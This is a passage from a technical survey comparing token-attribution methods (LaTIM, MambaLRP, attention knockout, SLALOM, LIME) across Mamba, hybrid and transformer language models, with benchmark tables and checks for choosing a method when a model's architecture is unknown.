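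To remove the error, Pitorro and Treviso propose a modified Mamba without this activation. The pieces then pass through unchanged and the contributions add up exactly, but the modified model needs further training. The explanation also describes the modified model, which may reach its predictions differently from the original.

The last column of the table suggests that retraining is unnecessary. SiLU(x) equals x times σ(x), so one can compute σ once from the total and multiply each piece by it. The products add up exactly in the original model, apart from the convolution's offset. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use this step in MambaLRP, and *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* uses it in its whole-block matrix. This step treats σ as a constant although it depends on the tokens, but LaTIM already treats the decay, the gate and Mamba-2's normalization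 that way. Pitorro and Treviso did not test this option.

LaTIM treats the decay as a constant, so, like hidden attention and MambaLRP, it ignores a token's effect on earlier content in the state, even when the contributions add up exactly.

LaTIM covers Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. *Mamba-3* (2026) changes the recurrence and uses complex-valued state transitions, so its token-to-token weights would have to be derived again. Pitorro and Treviso expect that hybrid models may also need adapted techniques, but they did not test any hybrids. Handling hybrids looks feasible in principle, because attention layers and Mamba layers both yield one vector per source token, and the same measure can score all of these vectors.

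### Error by depth and the cost of removing it

Pitorro and Treviso measured the error on a 48-layer Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. They trained variants on about a billion more tokens of web text, gradually replacing SiLU with another activation or with none, and then fine-tuned them to translate from German to English. COMET automatically measures translation quality (higher is better), and the alignment error measures how badly the scores match known word correspondences (lower is better).

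| Measure | SiLU | SiLU, further training | ReLU | No activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, layers 0–16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Error, layers 16–32 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Error, layers 32–48 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Alignment error | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| COMET | 83.4 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 83.3 |

The error is the average difference between the layer's real output and the sum of the contributions. It is not scaled by the size of the outputs, so we can't tell whether 0.57 is large without knowing their typical size. The error could rise with depth only because deeper layers produce larger outputs.

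Removing the activation lowered COMET by 0.1 points compared with the original model, and by 0.3 points compared with the model that kept SiLU and got the same further training, which is the fairer comparison. Both differences are small, and so is the gain, since the model without the activation and the further-trained model with SiLU have the same alignment error of 0.46. The approximation evidently didn't hurt in this test, but word alignment depends mainly on which contributions are largest, and a method can get those right while misjudging many smaller ones.

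### Copying a string

Pitorro and Treviso trained small eight-layer models to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator, a task for which the correct attributions are known. The model has to get the seventh token of the copy, for example, from the seventh token of the original. In a table with the copy along one side and the original along the other, a good explanation should give the highest scores to the cells on the diagonal. The AUC is the probability that a cell on the diagonal scores higher than one off it, which is 0.5 by chance. Average precision puts more weight on the cells with the highest scores.

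| Method | Mamba-1, AUC | Mamba-1, precision | Mamba-2, AUC | Mamba-2, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Mamba-Attention is the plain hidden attention matrix. LaTIM outperforms it and Mamba-Attribution by a narrow margin on Mamba-1 and a wide margin on Mamba-2. Both baselines cover only the recurrence. The comparison did not include the later matrix that also covers the convolution and the gate. That matrix would have been a stronger baseline, given how much it improved the results on images.

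The known answers are somewhat uncertain. The task fixes which token the model must copy, but not the position through which the information travels, and the convolution lets a neighbouring position carry it. Pitorro and Treviso counted three diagonals as correct because their heatmaps showed that the models had learned a pattern around the diagonal. They also chose the layer after observing where each model copies, which was layer 4 in Mamba-1 and layer 3 in Mamba-2. Both choices are reasonable, but they depend partly on the kind of heatmap that the test is meant to evaluate.

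MambaLRP's average precision and AUC look odd together. If the table covers only the original and the copy, random scores would get an average precision of about 0.06, so MambaLRP's 0.22 means that many of its highest scores are on correct cells. Its AUC is below 0.5, which means that many other correct cells rank near the bottom. Both results would be expected if some correct cells had large positive scores and others had large negative ones. LaTIM's best variant doesn't have this problem because its scores are vector lengths, which are never negative. Ranking MambaLRP's scores by absolute size might have given a quite different result, but Pitorro and Treviso do not say whether they tried this.

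### Matching words in translations

They also fine-tuned Mamba models to translate and checked whether the scores link each translated word to its source. For instance, if a model translates "Es wäre gut" as "It would be helpful", the scores should link "helpful" to "gut". The table gives the alignment error for Mamba-1.

| Method | Reference alignments, 130M | Reference alignments, 370M | Automatic alignments, German, 130M | Automatic alignments, French, 130M |
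|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole model* | | | | |
| MambaLRP | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| *Best single layer* | | | | |
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Among methods that combine all layers, MambaLRP beat LaTIM in every comparison. LaTIM's best single layer beat MambaLRP, but by only 0.04 for the smaller model on the reference alignments. The margin was much larger on the automatic alignments, which another alignment program produced.

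Using the best single layer is generous to LaTIM. The smaller model has 24 layers, so if Pitorro and Treviso chose the layer using the test sentences themselves, LaTIM's score is the best of 24 results, while MambaLRP had only one. The choice of layer can't explain LaTIM's whole advantage, because Mamba-Attention was also scored on its best layer and still got 0.84. But a user with no reference alignments wouldn't know which layer to use.

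Vector length also did better than ALTI in ten of the twelve single-layer comparisons across Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Ferrando and colleagues found the opposite in their deletion tests on transformers. The kind of test may explain this difference as much as the architecture does.

### Why MambaLRP wins one benchmark and loses another

LaTIM did not exist when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran their deletion benchmark, and Pitorro and Treviso report no deletion test. Only MambaLRP and the methods based on hidden attention appear in both papers' tests. MambaLRP beat Mamba-Attribution throughout the deletion benchmark and in all the translation tests on Mamba-1. Mamba-Attribution beat MambaLRP only on the copying task.

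A deletion test measures effects on the final output, so it counts every route through the network, whereas the copying test measures whether a particular pattern of flow between tokens appears in one chosen layer. A layer may carry a lot of information about a word even if later layers ignore that information. In that case, a high LaTIM score for the word in that layer and a low MambaLRP score would both be correct.

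A model that generates text also uses much more than the corresponding source word. The words "It would be" limit what can come next, whatever the German sentence contains. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they applied MambaLRP to a small Mamba model that continued 127 long documents. The most relevant tokens were spread over the whole context but markedly concentrated among the last few. Relevance scores with this pattern may describe the prediction correctly even if they fit a diagonal poorly.

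This explanation is probably incomplete, because ALTI-Logit also measures effects on the predicted word and still had an AUC of 0.85 on the copying task. The signs of the scores, or the way Pitorro and Treviso turned MambaLRP's output into a table, may account for part of the gap.

Who ran the tests also matters. In both papers, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the task and set up the competing methods, and their own method did best. Stefani and colleagues, who had no attribution method of their own, tested MambaLRP but not LaTIM. The most useful next step would be to run LaTIM on the classifiers from the deletion benchmark. LaTIM's ALTI-Logit variant yields scores for a whole model, but its weak alignment results give little reason to expect it to do best on that benchmark.

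### Passkeys and repeated words

Pitorro and Treviso used LaTIM to study why Mamba-2 models lose track of facts in long texts. In texts of 1,024 tokens, models of four sizes found a single hidden number at least 99% of the time. With two numbers under different names, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was right 81.7% of the time when the requested number came first and 43.6% when it came second. LaTIM's scores were also biased towards the first name and number. This match supports the heatmaps better than their appearance does, because the accuracy figures don't depend on any attribution method.

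In another task, the model had to name the three most frequent invented words in a text. One word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences had much higher scores than the rest. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that this may explain why the models count badly. A recurrence with a constant decay would give the latest occurrences the highest scores, since they would have faded least. The models must therefore treat later occurrences differently, perhaps by writing less of them into the state or by reading them less.

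## Blocking connections between tokens in Mamba and hybrid models

LaTIM estimates how much one token contributes to another, and attention knockout tests whether the model's answer depends on that contribution. A researcher cuts the connection between two tokens in some of the layers, runs the model again and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. Because the input stays intact, the result reflects that one connection, whereas deleting a word removes all of its connections at once.

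### Attention knockout in transformers

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used knockout to study how GPT-type models complete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. The model predicts the answer from the last token, "by", so information about the subject has to reach that position, and only attention moves information between positions.

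Setting a connection's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax blocks that connection. Its weight becomes zero, and the softmax scales up the other weights so that they still sum to one. If three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first leaves 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The effect of blocking is the relative change in the answer's probability, $(p_{\text{blocked}}-p)/p$.

Geva and colleagues tested about 1,200 facts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. They blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J, because the information may already have crossed in an earlier layer, in which case blocking a single layer would have no visible effect. Cutting the last token off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Cutting the last token off from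 the relation in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

### Cutting a connection in Mamba

Hidden attention gives Mamba a weight for every pair of tokens, so one can block a connection by setting its weight to zero. Mamba doesn't apply a softmax to these weights, so the others stay the same. In the earlier three-token example, the last row changes from (0.25, 0.5, 1) to (0, 0.5, 1). In a transformer, blocking a token also increases the weights on the remaining tokens, because the softmax renormalizes them. Equal drops after blocking therefore don't necessarily mean that the two architectures depend equally on the blocked token.

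Knockout misses a token's effect on earlier content in the state, because a blocked token still sets the decay at its own position. Hidden attention and MambaLRP also miss this effect.

The short convolution also lets information bypass a blocked connection. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, point out that the convolution spans four tokens in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, so the three positions after a blocked token also contain some of its information. When they subtracted a single connection's contribution, the model could often still refer to the blocked token. They therefore used a less selective method, replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which hides the token from all later positions at once.

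*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) went back to blocking single connections, by setting the hidden weights to zero. Endy and colleagues justify this on the grounds that it reproduces patterns known from transformers. But the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, so some information leaks past the block. This leak matters most for the last few words of a prompt, which usually express the relation. In a prompt ending in "Music is owned by", if each word is one token, the vector that enters the recurrence at "by" already contains pieces of "Music", "is" and "owned", and zeroing the weights of those three words doesn't remove them. Endy and colleagues nevertheless list the convolution among the "token-independent operations" that knockout can't explain.

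### Which patterns Mamba shares with transformers

They used 672 facts that all the models in the main comparison completed correctly, and again blocked connections in nine layers at a time. The table shows what happened when they blocked connections from different sources to the last token. They plot the changes without listing the values, so the comparison is mostly about where in the network a connection matters.

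| Blocked source | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation | Strong drop in early layers, fading later | Drop, then rise, in late layers | Drop, then rise, in late layers |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop, then sharp rise, in the last layers | No marked effect |
| First token | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |

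The result for the subject is the best supported, since it held for three sizes each of GPT-2, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and for Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter Mamba-1 model. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers are about 70% of the way through the network. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar band, in layers 43 to 48 of 64, using a less precise way of blocking connections.

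The difference in the relation row is much less certain. When Sen Sharma and colleagues hid the non-subject tokens in Mamba's early-middle layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 50%, which looks a lot like the transformer result. Their cut blocks the convolution route and hides the tokens from every later position, while the single-connection cut leaves both routes open. Mamba may well depend on the relation early, through a route that Endy and colleagues did not block.

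In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Blocking it in the last layer alone was enough to cause the sharp rise. Endy and colleagues don't explain this odd result. Since the models already got all 672 facts right, the block may just raise the probability of whichever word Mamba-1 ranks first. Repeating the experiment on facts the model gets wrong would show whether it does.

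The first-token row appears to conflict with a later measurement. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token dominates all others in Falcon-Mamba's hidden attention, and more so in deeper layers. But Endy and colleagues blocked the first token in the same model and did not find the dependence they saw in GPT-2. Both results can be right, because a large weight on a short vector contributes little, as Kobayashi and colleagues showed for BERT. Attention rollout would still credit the first token, because it uses the weights without accounting for vector length.

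In another experiment, Endy and colleagues sorted Mamba's channels by their learned decay and blocked only some of them between the subject and the last token. Blocking the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as blocking all the channels, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. Rollout on Mamba averages hidden attention over all channels, so it weights both groups equally despite this difference.

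Some differences between GPT-2 and Mamba have causes other than attention, since transformers also differ from one another. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based transformers, the early attention layers contribute more than the feed-forward layers to recalling a fact at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers were more important there in GPT-2.

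### Hybrid models and the layers that choose what to read

Hybrid models have both kinds of connection, usually with far fewer softmax layers than state-carrying layers. The figures for Qwen and Granite come from *Who Asks, Who Answers*, and those for Jamba and RecurrentGemma come from *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025).

| Model | State-carrying layers | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
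| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 24, Gated DeltaNet | 8 |
| Granite-4.0-H, 1B and 7B (IBM) | 36, Mamba-2 | 4 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 (AI21) | 28, Mamba | 4 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B (Google) | 26, gated recurrence | 12, limited to a window of 2,048 tokens |

Researchers have mostly credited the softmax layers with looking up information in the context. *Who Asks, Who Answers* tests what the other layers contribute. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model must give the value of one key. The four main models answered at least 99% of these prompts correctly.

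When Qwen3.5-9B was cut off before layer 19, a softmax layer, its answers stayed at chance level. Keeping that layer raised accuracy two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's level. In the intact model, this layer, called the reader, puts 83% of its attention on the correct entry.

Switching off the three linear-attention layers just before the reader, while leaving their feed-forward parts in place, reduced the reader's attention on the correct entry to 6%. The final answers were still all correct because later softmax layers found the entry instead, but the model's preference for the right value over an alternative fell by half. Smaller models did not recover this way. The same removal reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite-4.0-1B.

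One experiment tested what these layers do by using pairs of prompts with the same list, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". Copying the three layers' output at the final position from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt made the model give banana's value in 99 of 100 pairs, and the reader's attention moved to banana's entry. Copying the output of any other group of linear-attention layers had no effect.

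The reader compares a query from the final position with keys from the list, so the three layers could affect the query or the keys. When only the query was computed without these layers, the reader picked the correct entry in only about half the prompts. It always picked the correct entry when only the keys were computed without them. The layers therefore mainly build the query. They take the target from their recurrent state, since copying only that state just before the last token also redirected 99% of the answers.

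The mechanism also carries over between model families. The researchers replaced the two corresponding groups in Granite-4.0-7B with Qwen3.5-9B's three layers, including their feed-forward parts, and used linear maps to translate between the models' vectors. Granite's accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when its own groups were removed and 14% when only a linear map replaced them. The swap in the other direction worked poorly. For that test, the researchers cut Qwen off after the reader so that later layers couldn't help. Its accuracy was 46% with Granite's groups, 35% with its own layers removed, and 75% with them in place.

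Removing a layer can lower accuracy even when the task doesn't need that layer to move information between tokens. Switching off the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B reduced retrieval accuracy to 1%, but applying a linear map to each token separately restored it to 100%. For this task, the layers only had to re-encode each token.

### What the softmax weights leave out

For the mango prompt, an explanation built from the reader's attention weights would highlight the entry "mango=wood", from which the model fetched the answer. The model fetched this entry because the question contains the word "mango", which reached the reader through the state of the linear-attention layers. In the transplant experiment, the reader attends elsewhere even though the list and the question stay the same, so the softmax weights could not explain the change.

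Adding hidden attention for the linear-attention layers would help only partly. Rollout could then trace the question's "mango" to the final position, and then along the path that bypasses the reader. But rollout assigns half of each layer's total to that bypass regardless of what the query does, so the credit "mango" receives would not reflect its role in choosing the entry.

The choice of relevance propagation rules raises the same problem. CP-LRP is more consistent with MambaLRP, but it treats attention weights as constants, so it passes no relevance to the query, through which the linear-attention layers influence the reader. AttnLRP sends relevance to the query, and from there it could flow back through the recurrent state to the question. On a lookup task, combining MambaLRP with AttnLRP would therefore probably give the better explanation, despite being less consistent. *Who Asks,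 Who Answers* includes no attribution methods, so this prediction from the rules still needs to be tested.

Methods that use only the model's outputs should work without any of this. Deleting "mango" from the question removes the target, and deleting the entry removes the answer, so leave-one-out should give both a high score.

Redundancy limits what removal tests can show. In Qwen3.5-27B, several groups of linear-attention layers guide different readers. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%, but transplanting them together redirected 98% of the answers. So a knockout that has no effect doesn't show that the connection is unused. This also applies to the flat results for Mamba.

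### How alike the internals are

If Mamba and transformers compute in much the same way, methods made for one should work on the other. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) draw roughly this conclusion in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Mamba-130M, took an existing one for the transformer Pythia-70M, and ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the most similar pattern of activity. They call 99.98% of the Mamba features aligned, and expect circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering to transfer "with high fidelity".

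The evidence for this is thin. The similarity score is the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. "Aligned" means a score above 0.35, and the best score was 0.41. Two features that each fire on 100 tokens would score 0.41 if they had 58 of those tokens in common. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores and, as they acknowledge, have no baseline from random pairs. Chance alone could produce such scores if the features fire often enough, since two unrelated features that each fire on 55% of tokens would score 0.38. Pythia's dictionary is also larger than Mamba's (32,768 features versus 12,288), which gives each Mamba feature more candidates to match. The experiment did not include any attribution method or other transformer tool.

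Sen Sharma and colleagues have better evidence because they ran the tools. They copied internal vectors from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another and found that Mamba-2.8B, like GPT models, recalls facts through the early-middle layers at the subject's last token. A technique for editing single facts in transformers also worked on Mamba. Replacing the model's computation with a simple linear formula still gave more than half the right answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 of 26 in a Pythia model of the same size. But no part of the Mamba block specialized in the subject position as clearly as a transformer's feed-forward layers do.

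*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applied steering vectors, probes and a method for reading predictions from middle layers to Mamba and RWKV. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that such adaptations have had varying success. They list open questions for Mamba and RWKV, including how to trace causes through state updates, and say that many techniques do not directly apply to diffusion models, which refine a whole output step by step. They also warn that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks, an intervention can change which networks later layers use. Granite-4.0-7B is such a model, so blocking a connection in it could change the answer by rerouting tokens.

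The clearest case of a hidden difference is in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models from scratch on a similar lookup task. In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right continuation is 3, the value that followed the key "C" earlier. The transformer gave the right answer a probability of up to 100% and Mamba up to 90%. The transformer's first layer stored the key "C" at the position of its value, "3", where the second layer found it. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key one step further, to the position of the next key, "F". Mamba did not learn the task without the convolution.

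A hidden attention matrix that covers only the recurrence would therefore point to "F", which has nothing to do with the answer. LaTIM and the matrix for the whole block both include the convolution, so they could trace the information back to "C" and "3".

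## Choosing and checking a method when the model type is unknown

Hidden attention, relevance propagation and knockout all require the model's weights. People who use a commercial model can usually only submit text and read the answer, and they may not know what type of model produced it. They are limited to methods that change the input and compare the outputs, such as leave-one-out, LIME, SHAP and SLALOM. All of these will run, but users have to find out whether the scores are any good without looking inside the model.

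### What commercial interfaces return

These methods work best when the interface reports the probability of each answer token, an option usually called "logprobs". OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, says that support for options differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got probabilities from these two models after switching reasoning off, but the list came back empty when the user also asked for the answer in a fixed JSON format.

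Other companies have also restricted access to logprobs. In 2025, Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI accepted the logprobs option but ignored it. A user of Google's interface reports in *Get logprobs at output token level* that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected the request. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the only reliable check is to send a short request and see whether it returns logprobs. Asking for a plain "0" or "1" instead of JSON helps. Switching reasoning off also changes the computation, so the scores may not explain the answers the model gives when it reasons first.

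Without token probabilities, one can estimate a model's log odds by sending the same text many times and counting the answers, but a precise estimate takes many calls. If the model answers "positive" 90% of the time, 100 calls give its log odds with a standard error of about 0.33. If it answers "positive" 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that all 100 calls return "positive", which makes the estimate infinite. To fit a surrogate, it is usually better to send many different altered texts once each and fit directly to the 0/1 answers, because the regression averages out the noise.

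Anyone can inspect the layers of an open-weight model and, with enough hardware, run gradient-based methods on a private copy. But Leemann and colleagues had no information about GPT-4's structure. Even knowing that it was a transformer would not have been enough to determine whether SLALOM fits, because OpenAI's gpt-oss models are also transformers, and their extra softmax term breaks the premise of the proof behind SLALOM.

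### SLALOM on GPT-4

Leemann and colleagues worked under these conditions when they had two GPT-4 models label film reviews with 0 or 1. They fitted SLALOM-eff, which uses random pairs of words from each review, to the models' probabilities for the two labels on 500 inputs.

Five hundred pairs is a small sample. A review with 200 distinct words has 19,900 possible pairs, and each word would appear in only five of the 500 on average. SLALOM would have to estimate 399 free parameters from these outputs. The SLALOM paper found that 500 samples were enough for a good ranking on one of its own classifiers, but it did not check this on GPT-4. The demonstration therefore shows that SLALOM can be run on GPT-4 but does not establish that its scores are accurate, and the paper does not guarantee their accuracy.

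The instructions are another problem, because a one-layer softmax model divides its attention between their words and the words of the review. Suppose the instructions have as much weight as ten words of the review. A two-word input then gets 2/12, or 17%, of the attention, but a 200-word review gets 200/210, or 95%. SLALOM has no term for the instructions, so their influence is included in its scores for individual words. This influence is largest in short inputs, which are the ones SLALOM-eff uses. Adding a constant "instruction word" to the surrogate, with its own value and importance, could account for it.

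### Model-agnostic methods as the default

LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out, unlike SLALOM, make no assumption about softmax, so their justification still holds if the model turns out to be a Mamba model or a hybrid. This is a good reason to start with them when the architecture is unknown, as Leemann and colleagues suggest.

However, a method that assumes nothing false about a model's internals can still give a misleading summary of the model's behaviour. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, describe a model that returns 1 if either or both of two features are present. For example, a classifier might call a review negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful". If both words are present, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. No additive scores can describe this, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be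 1. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0, which suggests that neither matters. Shapley values give each word one half, which wrongly suggests that removing one would halve the output. SLALOM handles this redundancy well, because two words with the same value give the same average as one.

The altered texts are another weakness, because a chat model that receives "film somehow surprised" as a complete review may respond to how odd the request is. SHAP and LIME use the model's outputs on such texts to compute attributions, and deletion tests then use similar texts to evaluate those attributions. Edin and colleagues cite the related criticism that deletion tests can themselves be seen as attribution methods, so a high score may show only that the method being tested resembles the test.

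The cost also rises quickly. With LIME's default of 5,000 altered texts, explaining 100 reviews takes half a million calls.

SLALOM is still a reasonable choice if it predicts the model's outputs on new altered texts better than an additive surrogate does. Users can test this without knowing the architecture, and the result is more relevant to the explanation than the architecture's name.

### Repeating one word

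The following example uses an invented sentiment model that returns log odds. The first check is to send texts that consist of one word repeated several times:

| Copies of "superb" | Log odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.2 |

An additive model without an offset would have reached 16 by the eighth copy, so this model does not just add up its words. But it may not be a transformer, because a TF-IDF network that rescales its input to unit length also gives a flat response, and so does a recurrent model that forgets quickly.

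A rising response doesn't rule out a transformer either, because the instructions also receive attention. If they have the weight of ten copies of the word, the copies together get 9% of the attention when there is one, 17% when there are two, 50% when there are ten and 83% when there are fifty. The first few copies therefore have an almost additive effect. The test shows how the model responds to repetition but doesn't identify its architecture. Leemann and colleagues ran it on transformers and feed-forward networks, but not on Mamba.

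Text that repeats a word is also unusual, so conclusions about reviews should be based on tests with several words and with texts that grow more naturally, for example by adding sentences of praise.

### Comparing two surrogates on the same texts

The next check fits an additive surrogate and SLALOM to the same outputs and compares their predictions on texts not used for fitting. In the example, the fitting texts are every one-word and two-word text made from "superb", "slow" and "film". The test texts are longer and contain all three words once, twice or four times.

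| Text | Model's log odds | Additive | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Used for fitting* | | | |
| superb | 2.00 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| slow | −1.00 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| film | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| superb slow | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| superb film | 1.50 | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| slow film | −0.50 | −0.71 | −0.50 |
| *Held out* | | | |
| all three words, once each | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| all three words, twice each | 1.20 | 2.42 | 1.00 |
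| all three words, four times each | 1.20 | 4.92 | 1.00 |

The additive surrogate has an offset of −0.083 and weights of 1.875 for "superb", −0.625 for "slow" and 0 for "film". SLALOM gives the same words values of 2, −1 and 0, and "superb" counts three times as much as each of the others. The additive surrogate is slightly closer on the three-word text, with an error of 0.07 against SLALOM's 0.10. On the twelve-word text, its error is 3.72 against SLALOM's 0.20, so a test at a single length could have led to the wrong choice.

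Both surrogates should learn from the same shortened versions of a real review. They should then be tested on new versions, some missing only a few words, some missing half and some missing most. The better surrogate may differ between these groups. If the user wants to know what happens when one sentence is missing, only the results for light deletions matter.

Both surrogates may also be poor, so a baseline that always predicts the average output is a useful third comparison. Even if SLALOM predicts better than the other surrogate, that wouldn't prove the model is a transformer, since a linear classifier on suitably scaled TF-IDF entries can match SLALOM exactly.

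Leemann and colleagues compared surrogates fitted to the same texts, but they used only artificial data and the same range of text lengths for fitting and testing. Making this comparison on real reviews would show how much of SLALOM-fidel's lead comes from the softmax.

### A random ranking as the baseline

Both surrogates in the example rank "superb" first, "film" second and "slow" last. Removing the words from the three-word text in that order changes the log odds from 1.1 to −0.5, then to −1.0 and finally to 0 for the empty text. The average drop from the original 1.1 is 1.6, compared with 0.74 across all six possible orders, so the ranking is much better than a random one.

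Without the baseline, 1.6 means little, because some models change their output quickly whatever one removes. On a long text, shuffling the ranking a few dozen times gives the average and spread expected by chance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues included such a baseline in their experiments on Mamba.

However, beating a random ranking is a weak test, and it doesn't check the sizes of the scores. The additive surrogate passes as easily as SLALOM here, although its predictions for long texts are badly wrong.

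### Planting a shortcut

If the model can be retrained, one can teach it to rely on a known word and then check whether the attribution method finds that word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out such a procedure:

1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the data and choose a rule that links them to the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. In their experiments this made the datasets 20% larger.
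3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be right almost every time and the second only half the time.
5. Compute attribution scores for the first model and check whether the planted tokens rank at the top.

The fourth step checks that the model uses the planted tokens. In the experiments, models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate on the shortcut texts, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

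They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that also carries a state from token to token. They used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is present. In the third, the label depends on the order of two tokens. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for sentences from film reviews.

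| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, with context | LSTM, order | BERT, one token | BERT, with context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

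Gradient length was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on the rules with two tokens. A user who didn't know the architecture could easily have picked the wrong gradient method. LIME was never perfect on the harder rules, but it did reasonably well on both models, which supports using methods like it when the architecture is unknown.

The details of each method also mattered. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced the share from 0.99 to about 0.4. LIME did worse on average when it erased words than when it replaced them with a special token. Users of a chat interface may not have such a token, so LIME could work less well for them than in the table.

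The good result for gradient length on BERT seems to conflict with the poor deletion scores that Leemann and colleagues found for gradients. This may be partly because a length has no sign. It can show that a planted token matters but not which class the token supports, and a deletion test requires the supporting words to be ranked first.

This check shows whether a method can find one kind of strong cue. A method that finds a one-token cue may still miss a two-token cue, as Gradient × Input did on the LSTM. The results also come from one training run per model, and the retrained model may rely on different words than the original.

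Bastings and colleagues did not test Mamba or a TF-IDF network. The procedure should work on both, except that a TF-IDF network cannot learn the rule about order. The fourth step would show this, because the network's accuracy would stay at 50%.

Users who can't retrain a model could state the rule in the instructions, for example that any review containing "zorp" counts as negative. They would then have to confirm that the model follows the rule. This is a weaker test than retraining, because a word the instructions single out may affect the output differently from a word whose meaning the model learned in training.

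### Deletion scores from different models

A deletion score depends on the model as well as on the explanation. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two additive models of four features. The first weights the features 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second weights them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1 when all features are present, and each model's weights are its perfect attribution scores. Yet the average drop in output as features are deleted is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature.

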